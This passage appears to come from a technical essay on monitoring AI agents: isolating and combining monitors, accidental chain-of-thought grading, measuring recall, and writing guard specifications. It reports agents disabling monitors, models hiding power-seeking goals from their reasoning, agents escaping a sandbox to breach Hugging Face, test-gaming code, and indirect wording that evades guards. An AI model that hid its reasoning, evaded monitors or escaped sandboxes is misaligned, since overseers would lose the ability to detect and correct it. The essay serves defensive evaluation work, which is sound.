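Defenders of isolation can reply that a corrupted monitor is worse than a mistaken one. A mistaken monitor can still catch 90% of failures, and because its errors are stable, developers can measure and correct them. A corrupted monitor may fail when the monitored model misbehaves, and developers may take the lack of alerts as a sign that the model is behaving well. Earlier test results also no longer predict the corrupted monitor's performance.

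This reply matters most when isolation has a cost. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, for example, misses some evidence because it doesn't receive the output of the agent's tools. Suppose an isolated monitor misses a share $m_I$ of failures, while a less isolated one misses only $m_C$ as long as it is intact. If corruption disables the less isolated monitor in a share $c$ of failures, it misses $c+(1-c)\,m_C$ in total. The isolated monitor is better when

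$$c>\frac{m_I-m_C}{1-m_C}$$

If the isolated monitor misses 20% of failures and the other misses 10%, isolation is worthwhile once $c$, the share of failures affected by corruption, exceeds about 11%. Because $c$ is a share of failures and not of all runs, it can be high even when corruption is rare. An agent might disable its monitor in only one run in a thousand, but if nearly all the serious failures happen in those runs, $c$ is close to 1.

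The reply is therefore a good reason to isolate a monitor before spending much effort on its accuracy, but it doesn't show that isolation improves accuracy. On the kinds of input a monitor usually misses, an uncorrupted monitor is little better than a corrupted one. In Karne's tests, Llama Guard 3 caught 4% of the indirectly worded harmful requests that Gemma answered, so switching the guard off would have made little difference to those requests.

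Isolation can also make errors last longer. Letting only a few people change a monitor helps protect it from corruption, but it also makes mistakes harder to fix, so a developer who restricts access this way needs a quick and secure way to update the monitor.

### Grading the chain of thought by accident

Isolation in training depends on configuring many training runs correctly, and both OpenAI and Anthropic have made mistakes. OpenAI built an automatic detector, scanned past runs, and found that some graders had received the chains of thought of the models in training. Graders are language models whose scores help to set the reward in reinforcement learning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories (single attempts at a task).

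These graders were not safety monitors. But if a grader penalizes something in a model's reasoning, the model may learn to leave it out, and that evidence would then be missing for every monitor that reads the reasoning.

OpenAI concluded that the grading was unlikely to have done substantial damage, for two reasons. First, access to the reasoning had no easily measured effect on the grader's scores. Graders with and without access agreed about as often as two graders without access whose prompts differed slightly. Second, a score for how much monitors can learn from the reasoning stayed roughly constant over the affected stages of training. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on this score, but it didn't do the same for GPT-5.4 Thinking.

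Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation, read a draft of the analysis and published *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*. The reviewer mostly agrees with OpenAI and estimates that the evidence removed 80% of the extra concern that news of the grading would otherwise have caused.

The remaining concern is mostly about scale. If two graders without access to the reasoning disagree 3% of the time, the comparison can't rule out that access changed 1% of the scores. Redwood guesses that the training run might have used ten trillion tokens. If so, 1% of the affected 1.5% would be 1.5 billion tokens, which could be more training than in almost any published experiment on how quickly such pressure makes reasoning less informative.

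Redwood also describes a kind of damage that OpenAI's tests could have missed. Suppose the model mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, or 15 in every million of all trajectories, and the grader lowered its score only in those. (Redwood's text gives a figure ten times as high, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop mentioning the goal while the rest of its reasoning stayed the same, so the overall score would not change. Redwood estimates about a 3% chance that training suppressed something of this kind.

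OpenAI had also trained models with deliberate pressure on their reasoning. In all but one of these experiments, the pressure affected more samples than in any of the released models, and it did not change the measured features of the reasoning, which included how confident it sounded. Redwood finds this convincing for those features, but rare admissions of a bad goal might respond to pressure at a different rate.

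Even in the bad scenario, Redwood expects the model's reasoning would probably still reveal an attempt to do damage. The main loss would be early evidence about the model's goals, which might affect its behaviour in ways it doesn't write down. The review also relies on trust in OpenAI. Redwood says the published evidence would not persuade a reader who assumed the company had reported selectively.

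The review adds that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Mythos, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 to graders in 8% of reinforcement-learning episodes. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* had already criticised Anthropic for this, but noted that Anthropic's risk report did not rely much on readable reasoning. The same article praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding the problem, partly because its models stated bad intentions so openly. OpenAI's later discovery suggests that outsiders can't confirm isolation in training by reading what the finished model writes.

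A developer could prevent all such accidents and still get less informative reasoning from its models. Redwood mentions that developers often train new models on the outputs of old ones, which may pass on any damage, and that rewarding final answers can also change the reasoning that leads to them. Whatever caused the decline that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra, a monitor that reads Astra's reasoning now gets less information from it, however well OpenAI isolates the monitor.

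### Why separate monitors miss the same failures

A developer who can't make one monitor correct may add others, hoping that each will catch what the rest miss. If three monitors each miss 10% of failures and their misses are independent, all three miss only 0.1%. But monitors can miss the same failures even if their developers work separately.

Let $\theta(x)$ be the probability that a monitor misses failure $x$, taken over all the monitors that a given way of building them might produce. Suppose that separate teams build $n$ monitors in this way, and that for any one failure their misses are independent. The probability that all of them miss $x$ is then $\theta(x)^n$, and the share of failures that all of them miss is the average of this quantity, $\mathbb{E}[\theta^n]$. For two monitors,

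$$\mathbb{E}[\theta^2]=\left(\mathbb{E}[\theta]\right)^2+\mathrm{Var}(\theta)$$

The first term on the right is the prediction for independent misses. The variance is zero only if every failure is equally hard to catch. Otherwise, the monitors miss together more often than independence predicts. Keeping the teams apart can't remove the variance, because it comes from differences between the failures. The same equation applies when engineers commission several versions of a program in the hope that their bugs won't coincide.

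Suppose every monitor misses the same 5% of failures, and each independently misses any other failure with probability 0.1. A single monitor then misses $0.05+0.95\times0.1=14.5\%$ of failures, and $n$ monitors all miss a share of $0.05+0.95\times0.1^n$.

| Number of monitors | Missed by all | Missed by all if misses were independent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.5% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 5.95% | 2.1% |
| 3 | 5.1% | 0.3% |
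| 5 | 5.0% | 0.006% |

With three monitors, the true miss rate is about 17 times the prediction. Adding more monitors, however many, could reduce it by less than 0.1 percentage points. If the developer instead made half the failures in the shared blind spot no harder to catch than ordinary ones, the three monitors' miss rate would fall to 2.6%.

Comparing two monitors can show whether they tend to miss the same failures, which you can't tell from the average miss rate of a single monitor. In this example, the second monitor misses 41% of the failures that the first one misses. If their misses were independent, it would miss 14.5% of them.

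Monitors built in different ways can do better. If two kinds of monitor have miss probabilities $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, the share they both miss is

$$\mathbb{E}[\theta_A\theta_B]=\mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B]+\mathrm{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B)$$

The covariance between two monitors' misses can be negative if each monitor is strong where the other is weak. In the landing study, three monitors with different targets together missed 52% of the network's errors; they would have missed 49% if their misses had been independent. The different targets didn't produce a negative covariance, but they seem to have avoided most of the excess overlap.

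Several blind spots described earlier would make the same failures hard for every monitor to catch. Teams may train on the same public datasets, follow similar definitions of harm or give their monitors the same incomplete input. In the case of the mixed-up addresses, a leaked reply looks exactly like a correct one, so no combination of monitors that read the reply can tell them apart. Any rule for combining their verdicts is itself a monitor that reads one trace, so Xu's bound also applies to it.

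Wording is another shared difficulty, and its effect can be estimated from how often Karne's monitors flagged the same 647 harmful requests at three levels of explicitness. Llama Guard 3 missed 85% of the indirect versions, 23% of the direct ones and 6% of the blunt ones, while Qwen3Guard missed 60%, 11% and 1%. Averaged over the three wordings, the two guards missed 38% and 24%, so if their misses were independent, both would miss about 9%.

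If their misses are independent within each wording, they would both miss 51% of the indirect requests, 2.5% of the direct ones and almost none of the blunt ones, or about 18% overall. The shared weakness on indirect wording doubles the predicted number of joint misses. By the same calculation, all four of Karne's guards would miss 3.2% of requests, compared with 0.5% if wording made no difference.

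### Seven monitors and one budget for false alarms

Karne also tested combinations of monitors on the 344 requests that Gemma answered only in a softer version. Most combinations flagged a request if any of their monitors did. The table compares the best single monitor, gpt-oss-safeguard, with several combinations.

| Arrangement | Total false-positive rate | Missed out of 344 |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-safeguard alone | 1% | 153 |
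| gpt-oss-safeguard alone, looser threshold | 1.8% | 116 |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, each at its own 1% | 1.8% | 108 |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, stricter thresholds | 1% | 163 |
| WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard, averaged ranks | 1% | 133 |
| All seven monitors, stricter thresholds | 1% | 184 |

Adding WildGuard at its usual threshold reduces the number of missed requests from 153 to 108, but raises the total false-alarm rate to 1.8%. Loosening the threshold of gpt-oss-safeguard alone to reach the same rate would reduce misses to 116. At that rate, adding WildGuard therefore catches 8 more requests than using gpt-oss-safeguard alone.

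Each monitor has to flag fewer ordinary prompts to keep the combined false-positive rate at 1%, so it also catches fewer harmful ones. WildGuard alone misses 177 of the 344 harmful requests at a false-positive rate of 1%, but 221 at 0.5%. None of the 21 pairs did better than gpt-oss-safeguard alone when the system flagged any request that either monitor flagged. The best pair missed 163, with a 95% confidence interval of 145 to 180, so it may have been no worse than the single monitor. With all seven monitors, the thresholds have to be stricter still, which helps explain why the full set did worse than its best member.

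Averaging worked better for one pair. Karne ranked each monitor's score for a request against its scores for ordinary prompts, averaged the two ranks and set a single threshold on the result, so two moderately suspicious scores could together trigger a flag. Combined this way, WildGuard and gpt-oss-safeguard missed 133 requests and were the only one of the 21 pairs to beat the best single monitor. Part of the improvement may be luck, since this was the best of 21 attempts. Averaging made every pair that included Llama Guard 3 worse, because that guard's poor ranking degraded the combined one.

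Shared misses explain only part of these results. Fifteen of the 21 pairs missed more requests together than they would have if their misses were independent, but only 3 to 23 more. The best pair missed 163 requests, compared with the 149 expected under independence. Stacking therefore fell short mostly because of the limit on false alarms.

The monitors may have more in common than the small excess suggests. Karne selected the 344 requests because softer wording got them past Gemma, and all seven monitors also do worse on softer wording. Because the requests share this difficulty, they differ less in ways that could make the monitors miss the same ones. Over all three wordings, the calculation for Llama Guard 3 and Qwen3Guard suggests a much larger overlap.

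The monitors also shared some data, because Karne trained both activation probes on prompts from WildGuardMix and built Latent Guard from the same collection. An operator who wants monitors that miss different things would do better to vary the training data, the input and the target than to buy several products trained for the same purpose.

### Does separation itself make monitoring fail?

McCann takes the argument against isolation further and claims that monitoring fails because the monitor is a separate system. In McCann's view, every system that acts in the world has two boundaries: what it can do and what its controls cover. Capabilities outside the controls create risk, and controls on capabilities the system doesn't have are "theater". McCann considers it inevitable that the two boundaries will diverge, because a monitor can observe only what the monitored system exposes and the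 two systems change at different times.

To show how much this matters, McCann supposes that a monitor covers 99% of the routes by which an agent can act. If each action independently has a 1% chance of using an uncovered route, the probability that at least one of $n$ actions escapes the monitor is

$$1-0.99^n$$

This comes to 63% after 100 actions and 99.996% after 1,000.

The arithmetic is right, but it is about how many routes the monitor covers, not whether the monitor is separate from the agent. A check built into the agent's own program that covered 99% of the routes would leave the same gap. The calculation also equates the share of routes covered with the share of actions covered, although an agent may never use the uncovered route or may use it all the time.

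Most actions that escape a monitor are harmless too. If one action in 10,000 is harmful, as in the earlier example of a million actions, and harm is no more likely on an uncovered route, the chance that 1,000 actions include a harmful one that escapes is about 0.1%. That chance would be far higher if the agent tended to use uncovered routes for harmful actions. That possibility is a strong reason to cover every route, but a separate monitor can do so just as well as an integrated one.

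McCann's remedy also relies on separation, so separation can't be what makes oversight fail. The agent's program can only describe the action it wants in a structured request. A single boundary, separate from the program, checks every request and then performs the action or refuses. McCann reports 454 machine-checked theorems about this design in a companion paper, and says that developers can't add the design to an existing system as an extra layer. The design meets Anderson's requirement that the system always invoke the check, and it makes the mechanism much easier to verify.

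McCann avoids the contradiction partly by definition, since a monitor that can block actions counts as a governance boundary rather than a monitor. Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code, which can block a command before it runs, would be a boundary by this definition, though an incomplete one, because it doesn't check edits to files inside the project. The criticism then applies only to monitors that can observe but not intervene. Such a monitor can't prevent the first harmful action, but that is because it can't intervene, and it would be equally true if the monitor were part of the agent.

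McCann also appeals to Rice's theorem, which implies that no algorithm can determine, for every possible program, whether the program's actions will comply with a policy that some programs satisfy and others don't. The proposed boundary avoids this problem by checking something simpler, such as whether a request has the required permission. A monitor that judges one proposed action at a time doesn't have to predict the behaviour of every possible program either, but it can still misjudge an action.

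The agent that tried to delete branches from a shared server may well have had permission to delete branches, but the question was whether the user's request to "clean up old branches" covered those particular ones. A permission check can't settle that unless someone has already written the answer into the permissions. McCann concedes the general point that a system with a bad policy will enforce it faithfully. A developer could place a learned monitor at the boundary to judge what the user meant. The agent could neither alter nor avoid that monitor, but the monitor could still mistake a passing remark for consent to the deletion.

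## How can anyone tell what a monitor misses?

When a monitor mistakes a passing remark for consent to a deletion, it raises no flag, and the deletion looks like any other permitted command in the logs. People usually review only the cases the monitor flags. Those cases are enough to calculate its precision, the share of flags that are correct, but not its recall, the share of failures it flags, because recall also depends on how many failures are among the cases nobody has reviewed.

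In the earlier example of an agent that takes a million actions, the monitor catches 90 of the 100 harmful ones. The other 10 are among the 989,911 actions it passes. A reviewer who checked 1,000 of these at random would have about a 1% chance of finding any of the 10.

### What a clean sample proves

Suppose reviewers check $n$ unflagged cases at random and find no misses. If a share $p$ of all unflagged cases were misses, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^n$. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for $p$ gives

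$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

If reviewers check $n$ randomly chosen unflagged cases and find no misses, they can be 95% confident that misses make up less than about $3/n$ of all unflagged cases. With 1,000 checks, the limit is 0.3%.

But 0.3% of the unflagged actions in the example is nearly 3,000. If the monitor caught 90 harmful actions and missed 3,000, its recall would be about 3%, and 1,000 clean checks can't rule that out. To establish a recall of at least 90%, the reviewers would need about 297,000 checks without finding a miss. Even a monitor with exactly 90% recall would usually fail this test, because a sample of that size would contain three of its misses on average.

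The same limit applies to perfect scores on tests. When Xu gave six models the customer's true value and a rule for comparing it with the reply, they made no errors. With 80 trials of each kind, Xu reports a lower bound of 95.5% on their accuracy. (The $3/n$ rule gives about 96%. Xu's figure matches a two-sided interval, which is slightly wider.)

The calculation also assumes that reviewers recognise every miss they see. If they recognise only a share $r$ of misses, the limit rises to $3/(rn)$. The paid testers in Anthropic's study refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands they saw. Reviewers who recognised misses at that rate would need over seven times as many checks to reach the same limit.

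A developer could save effort by reviewing the cases that scored just below the threshold. This is a good way to find chance misses, but a monitor may give very low scores to failures in its blind spot. In the example with blunt and indirect wording, the harmful indirect requests had an ideal score of 0.01, so someone working down from the threshold would reach them last.

OpenAI automates some of this checking. Its *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes a system for the company's own agents in which activation probes screen activity first and a language model reviews what they flag. The language model also receives a random 5% of what the probes don't flag, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised Actions*. If the probes missed 20 failures, the sample would have a 64% chance of including at least one.

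Using a language model makes it practical to check a large sample, but the check reveals only misses that the language model can detect. Some of OpenAI's most sensitive traffic, including the training runs of its most advanced models, skips the probes and goes straight to the language model. The 5% sample can't show what the language model misses in that traffic.

### Scoring a monitor with the answer in hand

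Developers can run a monitor on cases where they already know what went wrong, instead of searching for rare misses. The result depends on what other information the monitor has about those cases. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues studied this in *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), using ordinary mistakes on physics problems as a stand-in for misbehaviour.

Three language models each answered 79 difficult questions in numbered steps, producing 237 solutions. Physicists and language models looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the solutions, 130 were sound, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 reached the correct answer but contained an error.

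In one of the 24, the question was whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player fits a mute. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude falls, which is a different quantity. An agent that cheats on its tests can leave a similar record of an acceptable result reached by a faulty process.

Eight language models then acted as monitors, judging whether each solution contained an error and, if so, where the first error appeared. They did this once without the correct answer and once with an answer certified as correct. The instructions included a warning that a correct answer doesn't guarantee sound reasoning.

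| Average over eight monitors | Without the answer | With the certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy, all solutions | 0.637 | 0.796 |
| Balanced accuracy, correct answers only | 0.586 | 0.597 |
| Share of errors located at the right step | 0.261 | 0.379 |

Most of the improvement in catching errors came from the 83 wrong answers, where recall rose by 30 percentage points. On the 24 correct answers with a hidden error, recall fell from about 52% to 44%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so the study provides no evidence of a gain but doesn't establish a decline.

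A monitor can score well on this test without reading any reasoning. A rule that flags a solution whenever its final answer differs from the certified one would catch 83 of the 107 flawed solutions and raise no false alarms. Its balanced accuracy would be 0.888, compared with 0.844 for the best monitor without the certified answer, but it would miss all 24 hidden errors.

The certified answer also hid differences in ability between the models. Without it, the small model Qwen3-32B had a balanced accuracy of 0.528, close to chance, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844. With it, Qwen caught 96% of the solutions with wrong answers and Fable 99%.

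The 24 hidden errors are weaker evidence about serious failures, because only two undermined the argument for the answer. The rest were in side remarks, attempts that the model abandoned or repaired, or calculations that didn't affect the result. A developer might not mind if a monitor passed most of those. The lead author also had to settle the label for 16 of the 24.

### Swapping the certified answer

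Solutions with right and wrong answers may differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues ran a second experiment in which they changed only the certificate. They told seven monitors that the wrong answers in 82 solutions were certified correct.

When monitors received the false answer, the share of solutions they flagged was 66 percentage points lower than with the true answer and 39 points lower than with no answer. The false answer therefore made them miss errors they could find unaided. In 177 cases, a monitor working without an answer had identified the exact step containing the error. The monitors passed 2 of these solutions when they received the true answer and 98 when they received the false one.

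The monitors also received false certificates for 50 sound solutions, and flags rose by 58 points. In 83% of the new flags, the monitor placed the error in a step of the reasoning rather than in the conclusion, although the reference labels recorded no error there. A reader could easily believe that the monitor had checked the argument.

False certificates also made stronger monitors miss wrong answers. Fable 5 flagged 83% of the solutions with wrong answers when it had no certificate and 19% when it had a false one.

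Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge that trusting a reliable certificate is reasonable. But a developer who tests a monitor with a certificate measures both how well it checks the argument and how well it compares answers. The second ability may be useless in deployment, where nobody knows the right answer in advance. Certificates can also be wrong by accident. Of the 99 physics questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had reference answers they judged incorrect or physically defective.

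A coding agent may submit its work with a report that all tests passed. If a monitor treats that report as proof of sound work, it will pass code that games the tests. This is a guess, since Yeadon and colleagues didn't study deliberate cheating, but the small monitor in *AutoMonitor-Bench* missed such code more often after training. Yeadon and colleagues recommend testing monitors without the answer and reporting recall separately for cases where the outcome reveals the failure. Karne's separate figures for answered and refused requests serve the same purpose.

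### A benchmark that two judges approved

The test cases can also have flaws that nobody notices by reading them. For an earlier version of the experiments on leaked personal data, Xu hand-wrote a pair of values for each of 40 kinds of information, one belonging to the customer and one to somebody else. The two values had to look equally plausible, so that no monitor could recognise a leak from the reply alone. Two language models independently judged all 40 pairs and approved every one.

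Xu then applied a sign test, which counts how often a difference goes in the same direction. In 28 of the pairs, one value was clearly larger, later or of a higher tier than the other, and in 25 of those, that value was the other person's. If the direction were random, a split at least this uneven would happen about 3 times in 100,000. A monitor could therefore beat chance by flagging large values, without identifying whose they were.

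Xu replaced the handwritten pairs with random draws, and three findings fell:

- One model had scored 50% under every procedure, and Xu had concluded that no procedure could help it. It now reached 79%.
- Reasoning before the verdict had seemed to make monitors worse. The comparison now went the other way.
- Models that had the customer's true value but no comparison rule had scored 90%. They now scored 68.2%, because they had partly been relying on the size of the values.

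The flaw had made some monitors look better than they were and another look worse, so a developer couldn't have corrected for it by assuming that the scores were too high. (Xu later withdrew a fourth claim, that the monitors' shortfall had nothing to do with capability, after an added instruction removed much of the shortfall.)

The judges probably missed the bias because each pair was plausible by itself. The pattern existed only across the whole set, so counting was a better way to find it than reading. The second judge assessed the pairs in the same way as the first, so its approval added little. In a version of the test with longer transcripts, an automatic check also found two pieces of filler text that happened to contain possible answers.

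### What OpenAI and Anthropic publish

Outsiders have even less evidence than developers for judging a company's monitoring. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* (2026), from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, examines how companies monitor the agents that do their internal work. In offline monitoring, a monitor reviews an agent's actions afterwards, and people look at the cases it flags. GovAI knew of only two companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, that had published anything about this kind of monitoring.

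Both companies test their monitors on synthetic attacks, which are transcripts that developers construct to contain harmful actions. Anthropic publishes how often its monitors flag these transcripts, but not how often the transcripts reach a human reviewer. Later filters can discard a flag, so a flagged transcript may never be reviewed.

OpenAI reported that its monitor had flagged every case that employees independently reported. AI News' *OpenAI uses GPT-5.4 to monitor AI agents, revealing misalignment risks* adds that about 1,000 conversations triggered moderate-severity alerts, many of them from deliberate tests, and that none triggered the highest level. Employee reports are a useful check because they don't depend on the monitor. But as GovAI points out, outsiders learn little from comparing these reports with the monitor's flags if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

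For example, if employees had reported only the blunt requests in Karne's tests, such a comparison would have put Llama Guard 3's recall at 94%, even though it missed most of the indirect requests. A lack of alerts at the highest level is just as ambiguous, because it could mean that no agent was scheming or that the monitor missed one that was.

GovAI recommends that companies publish four figures:

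1. the share of model outputs they monitor, for each type of deployment
2. the share of synthetic attacks that the monitoring pipeline sends to human review
3. the share of those reviewed attacks that the reviewers escalate
4. the time between an attack and its detection

It also recommends making synthetic attacks resemble those a real model might attempt, because otherwise the figures for review and escalation are of little use for understanding real attacks.

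A worked example shows why the flagging rate is not enough. Suppose a company's agents attempt 1,000 attacks, spread evenly over its traffic.

| Stage | Share that passes to the next stage | Attacks remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The company monitors the traffic | 90% | 900 |
| The monitor flags the attack | 80% | 720 |
| The pipeline sends the flag to a person | 70% | 504 |
| The person escalates the case | 80% | 403 |

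The company catches 40% of the attacks, although it could truthfully report that its monitor flags 80% of the attacks the monitor sees. A monitor that flagged every attack it saw would raise the share caught only to 50%. In this example, the pipeline loses more attacks between the flag and the reviewer than at any other stage, and Anthropic's figures don't cover that stage.

The total would be lower if attacks were more common in unmonitored traffic. If half of all attacks happened in the unmonitored tenth, the company would catch about 22%. A gap of that size is realistic. About 10% of the traffic OpenAI meant to monitor from Codex, its coding agent, may have gone unreviewed between May and July 2026. Two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, made that finding, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI*, a Spanish-language news report.

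OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) states that the company monitors all internal deployments that use tools and most other settings, but doesn't give a percentage. Diario TI reports that the most urgent alerts usually reach the responsible teams within 15 minutes. OpenAI's October account of the system compares monitors built on different models but doesn't include detection rates. It reports that monitors using GPT-5.6 Sol caught significantly more cases, partly because OpenAI had optimised the instructions for Sol.

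### Replaying the Hugging Face incident

The most prominent test of OpenAI's new system replayed a failure from July 2026. During an internal cybersecurity evaluation, agents escaped their sandbox, an environment meant to keep them off the internet. They then broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI realised its own models were responsible only after Hugging Face published an account of the attack, according to The Decoder's *New reports reveal the extent of OpenAI's loss of control*.

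In October, OpenAI ran the recorded activity through its expanded monitoring system. Business Today's *How OpenAI is monitoring its advanced AI models* reports that the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. In the original incident, the agents breached Hugging Face more than 30 hours later. If someone had acted on such an alert in July, OpenAI could probably have prevented the breach.

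The replay is good evidence that the new system can detect this incident quickly, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's monitors have become better at recognising misbehaviour. OpenAI originally missed the incident because no misalignment monitor was running on the evaluation in July, and an older monitor might also have flagged it if OpenAI had switched it on.

The replay also can't show how people would have responded. Because false alarms are frequent, OpenAI alerts staff around the clock only for the training of its most advanced models. For most other traffic, it sends urgent notifications only during working hours. The July incident began in an evaluation, so an alert at night might have waited until morning.

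Most importantly, OpenAI expanded the system after the incident, so its developers knew what kind of failure to look for even if they didn't tune the monitors to this case. The replay is also close to a single trial, because all the recorded activity belongs to one incident. A monitor that caught only 5% of such incidents would have a 5% chance of passing, so one success can't rule out a recall that low by the standard used for random checks. OpenAI ran the replay itself and has published no independent validation.

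OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* acknowledges a similar limit in testing the models themselves. After identifying a failure, OpenAI often creates a fixed test to check whether later models repeat it. A central research question, in OpenAI's view, is how well such measurements carry over to unfamiliar situations.

A live case from September is more informative in one respect, because nobody had scripted the failure. It was another sandbox escape, in which a model in training reached the internet from an environment that should have been cut off. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. But a list of successful detections can't be used to calculate recall, because it leaves out any escapes the monitors missed.

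A developer could learn more about unfamiliar failures by keeping a dated copy of each monitor and testing it on incidents that come to light later. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in August, claimed that the company's production safeguards would have detected the July attack. If those safeguards dated from before July, nobody could have fitted them to the incident, and replaying the attack through them would be a fairer test than the one in October. Such a test could still use only failures that somebody eventually noticed, and OpenAI learned of this one because the victim had noticed it first.

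## How are monitor specifications written and tested?

A developer can find mistakes in a specification before training a monitor by having people or language models apply the written rules to invented cases and comparing their verdicts. How easily the developer can correct a mistake depends on the form of the specification. The three main forms are a list of categories with labelled examples, a constitution from which a language model generates training data, and a policy that the monitor reads each time it runs.

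### A category list with labelled examples

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) defines six categories for Meta's first guard: violence and hate, sexual content, guns and illegal weapons, controlled substances, suicide and self-harm, and criminal planning. Each has a short guideline on what counts as a violation. The guard's prompt contains the categories, the conversation, the output format, and an instruction to judge either the user's messages or the model's replies. The verdict begins with "safe" or "unsafe", and the probability of that first word is the guard's score.

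The guard learned what counts as unsafe from labelled examples. The researchers took opening prompts from an Anthropic dataset and had a Llama model write replies, some helpful and some refusing. Meta's red team, people who test models by attacking them, labelled the prompts and replies. The resulting 13,997 pairs cover the categories very unevenly, with 3,915 prompts for criminal planning and 89 for suicide and self-harm. The test set is a quarter of the data, so it contains only about 22 suicide and self-harm prompts, too few to measure recall on that category precisely.

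The researchers also altered some examples so that the guard would follow the category list in its prompt instead of memorising the categories. In some examples, they removed categories that the text did not violate and kept the label. In others, they removed every category the text violated and changed the label to "safe".

Inan and colleagues report AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision across all levels of recall. On Meta's own test prompts, Llama Guard scored 0.945 and OpenAI's moderation tool 0.764, but only Llama Guard had been trained on Meta's categories. On OpenAI's test set, OpenAI's tool scored 0.856. Llama Guard scored 0.837 with its own categories in the prompt, 0.847 with OpenAI's, and 0.872 with OpenAI's plus a few examples of each. Switching to OpenAI's categories alone improved the score by only 0.01, which suggests that most of Llama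 Guard's verdicts came from a general idea of harm learned in training.

### A constitution that generates the training data

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes monitors that Anthropic trained from written lists of harmful and harmless topics. In its example on chemical weapons, the harmful list covers acquiring, producing and weaponising the most tightly controlled chemicals, while the harmless list includes household products and school chemistry.

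A language model without safety training writes requests for each topic, then harmful and harmless replies to them. A second model removes accidental refusals. The researchers translate and paraphrase the examples, generate attacks automatically, and add ordinary harmless text. They then fine-tune one classifier on requests and another on replies.

The reply classifier produces a score after every token, so the system can stop a reply partway through. Its loss for a reply of $T$ tokens is

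$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{NTP}}+\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}(y,p_t)$$

where $y$ is the label of the whole reply, $p_t$ is the score after $t$ tokens and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{BCE}}$ is cross-entropy. The first term, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards the classifier for predicting the next token, which keeps training from distorting the language model too much. If each $p_t$ is free to vary, its ideal value is the share of replies with that beginning that turn out to be harmful. The classifier may therefore wait until a reply has already become dangerous. In a test on 10,000 replies to attacks, the system blocked 96.7%, but in 117 cases harmful information got out before the reply stopped.

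Anthropic offered outside testers up to $15,000 to find a universal jailbreak, a method of getting detailed answers to nearly all the dangerous questions in a field. About 183 active testers spent an estimated 4,720 hours on a prototype. None of their 113 reports showed it answering all ten target questions with even half the detail an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused 44% of ordinary traffic, too much for a usable product.

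The researchers then expanded the harmless list, adjusted the thresholds and trained new classifiers for chemical weapons. The new classifiers blocked over 95% of a set of automated attacks, compared with 14% without classifiers. They raised the refusal rate on 5,000 ordinary conversations by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 more refusals. Human testers had not attacked this version, so the best evidence of robustness and of few false alarms came from different monitors.

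*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that is still trained on data generated from a constitution but receives different input. The old reply classifier received only the reply, so it could miss replies that are recognisably harmful only alongside the request. The new classifier reads both. This needed no special training, so the researchers could reduce the blind spot without changing the specification.

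Testers found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 queries to this classifier, compared with 13 in 695,000 queries to the old pair. The rate is about half, but a difference at least this favourable would occur by chance about a quarter of the time if the systems were equally robust. In the final version, an activation probe screens all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to a stronger classifier combined with a probe. This version flagged 0.05% of production traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of attacks, nobody found a method that got answers to all eight target questions as detailed as an unprotected model's.

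### A policy the monitor reads at run time

OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, released in 2025, takes its policy as part of the input. *PAM* (2025) describes it as a reasoning model in two sizes, 20 and 120 billion parameters. OpenAI used its internal safety policies to train the model to interpret a developer's rules. In *SafePyramid* (2026), the model receives the policy and output format as developer instructions and the conversation as a user message. It then reasons about how the policy applies and gives a verdict.

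*CourtGuard* (2026) gives an example of such a policy. For each category, the policy lists what violates it (label 1) and what it allows (label 0). For example, medical advice without a disclaimer gets a 1, and general educational information gets a 0.

The smaller model averaged 0.81 on seven benchmarks in *PAM*'s comparison, with individual scores from 0.69 to 0.93. It also did best among Karne's seven monitors on the indirect requests that Gemma answered. Neither result shows how well it would follow an unusual policy. Most benchmarks reflect common ideas of harm, so a model could score well while making little use of the written rules.

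*LPG* (2026) tests this directly on other monitors. It takes cases that break rules, deletes only those rules from the policy, and checks whether the verdict changes to "safe". The verdict changed in 64% of cases for Qwen3-4B, 82% for the same model with reasoning turned on, and only 36% for DynaGuard-8B, a guard built to apply rules given at run time. A model that rarely flags anything could also do well on this test, which may have helped Qwen3-4B without reasoning. But a difference in how often they flag can't easily explain the gap between DynaGuard and the reasoning version, because their F1 scores under the full policy were almost the same (57% and 55%). DynaGuard had probably learned what usually counts as a violation and kept flagging it after the rule was gone.

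A developer who deletes a rule from the prompt therefore can't assume the monitor has stopped enforcing it. The table shows what an operator can change in each form.

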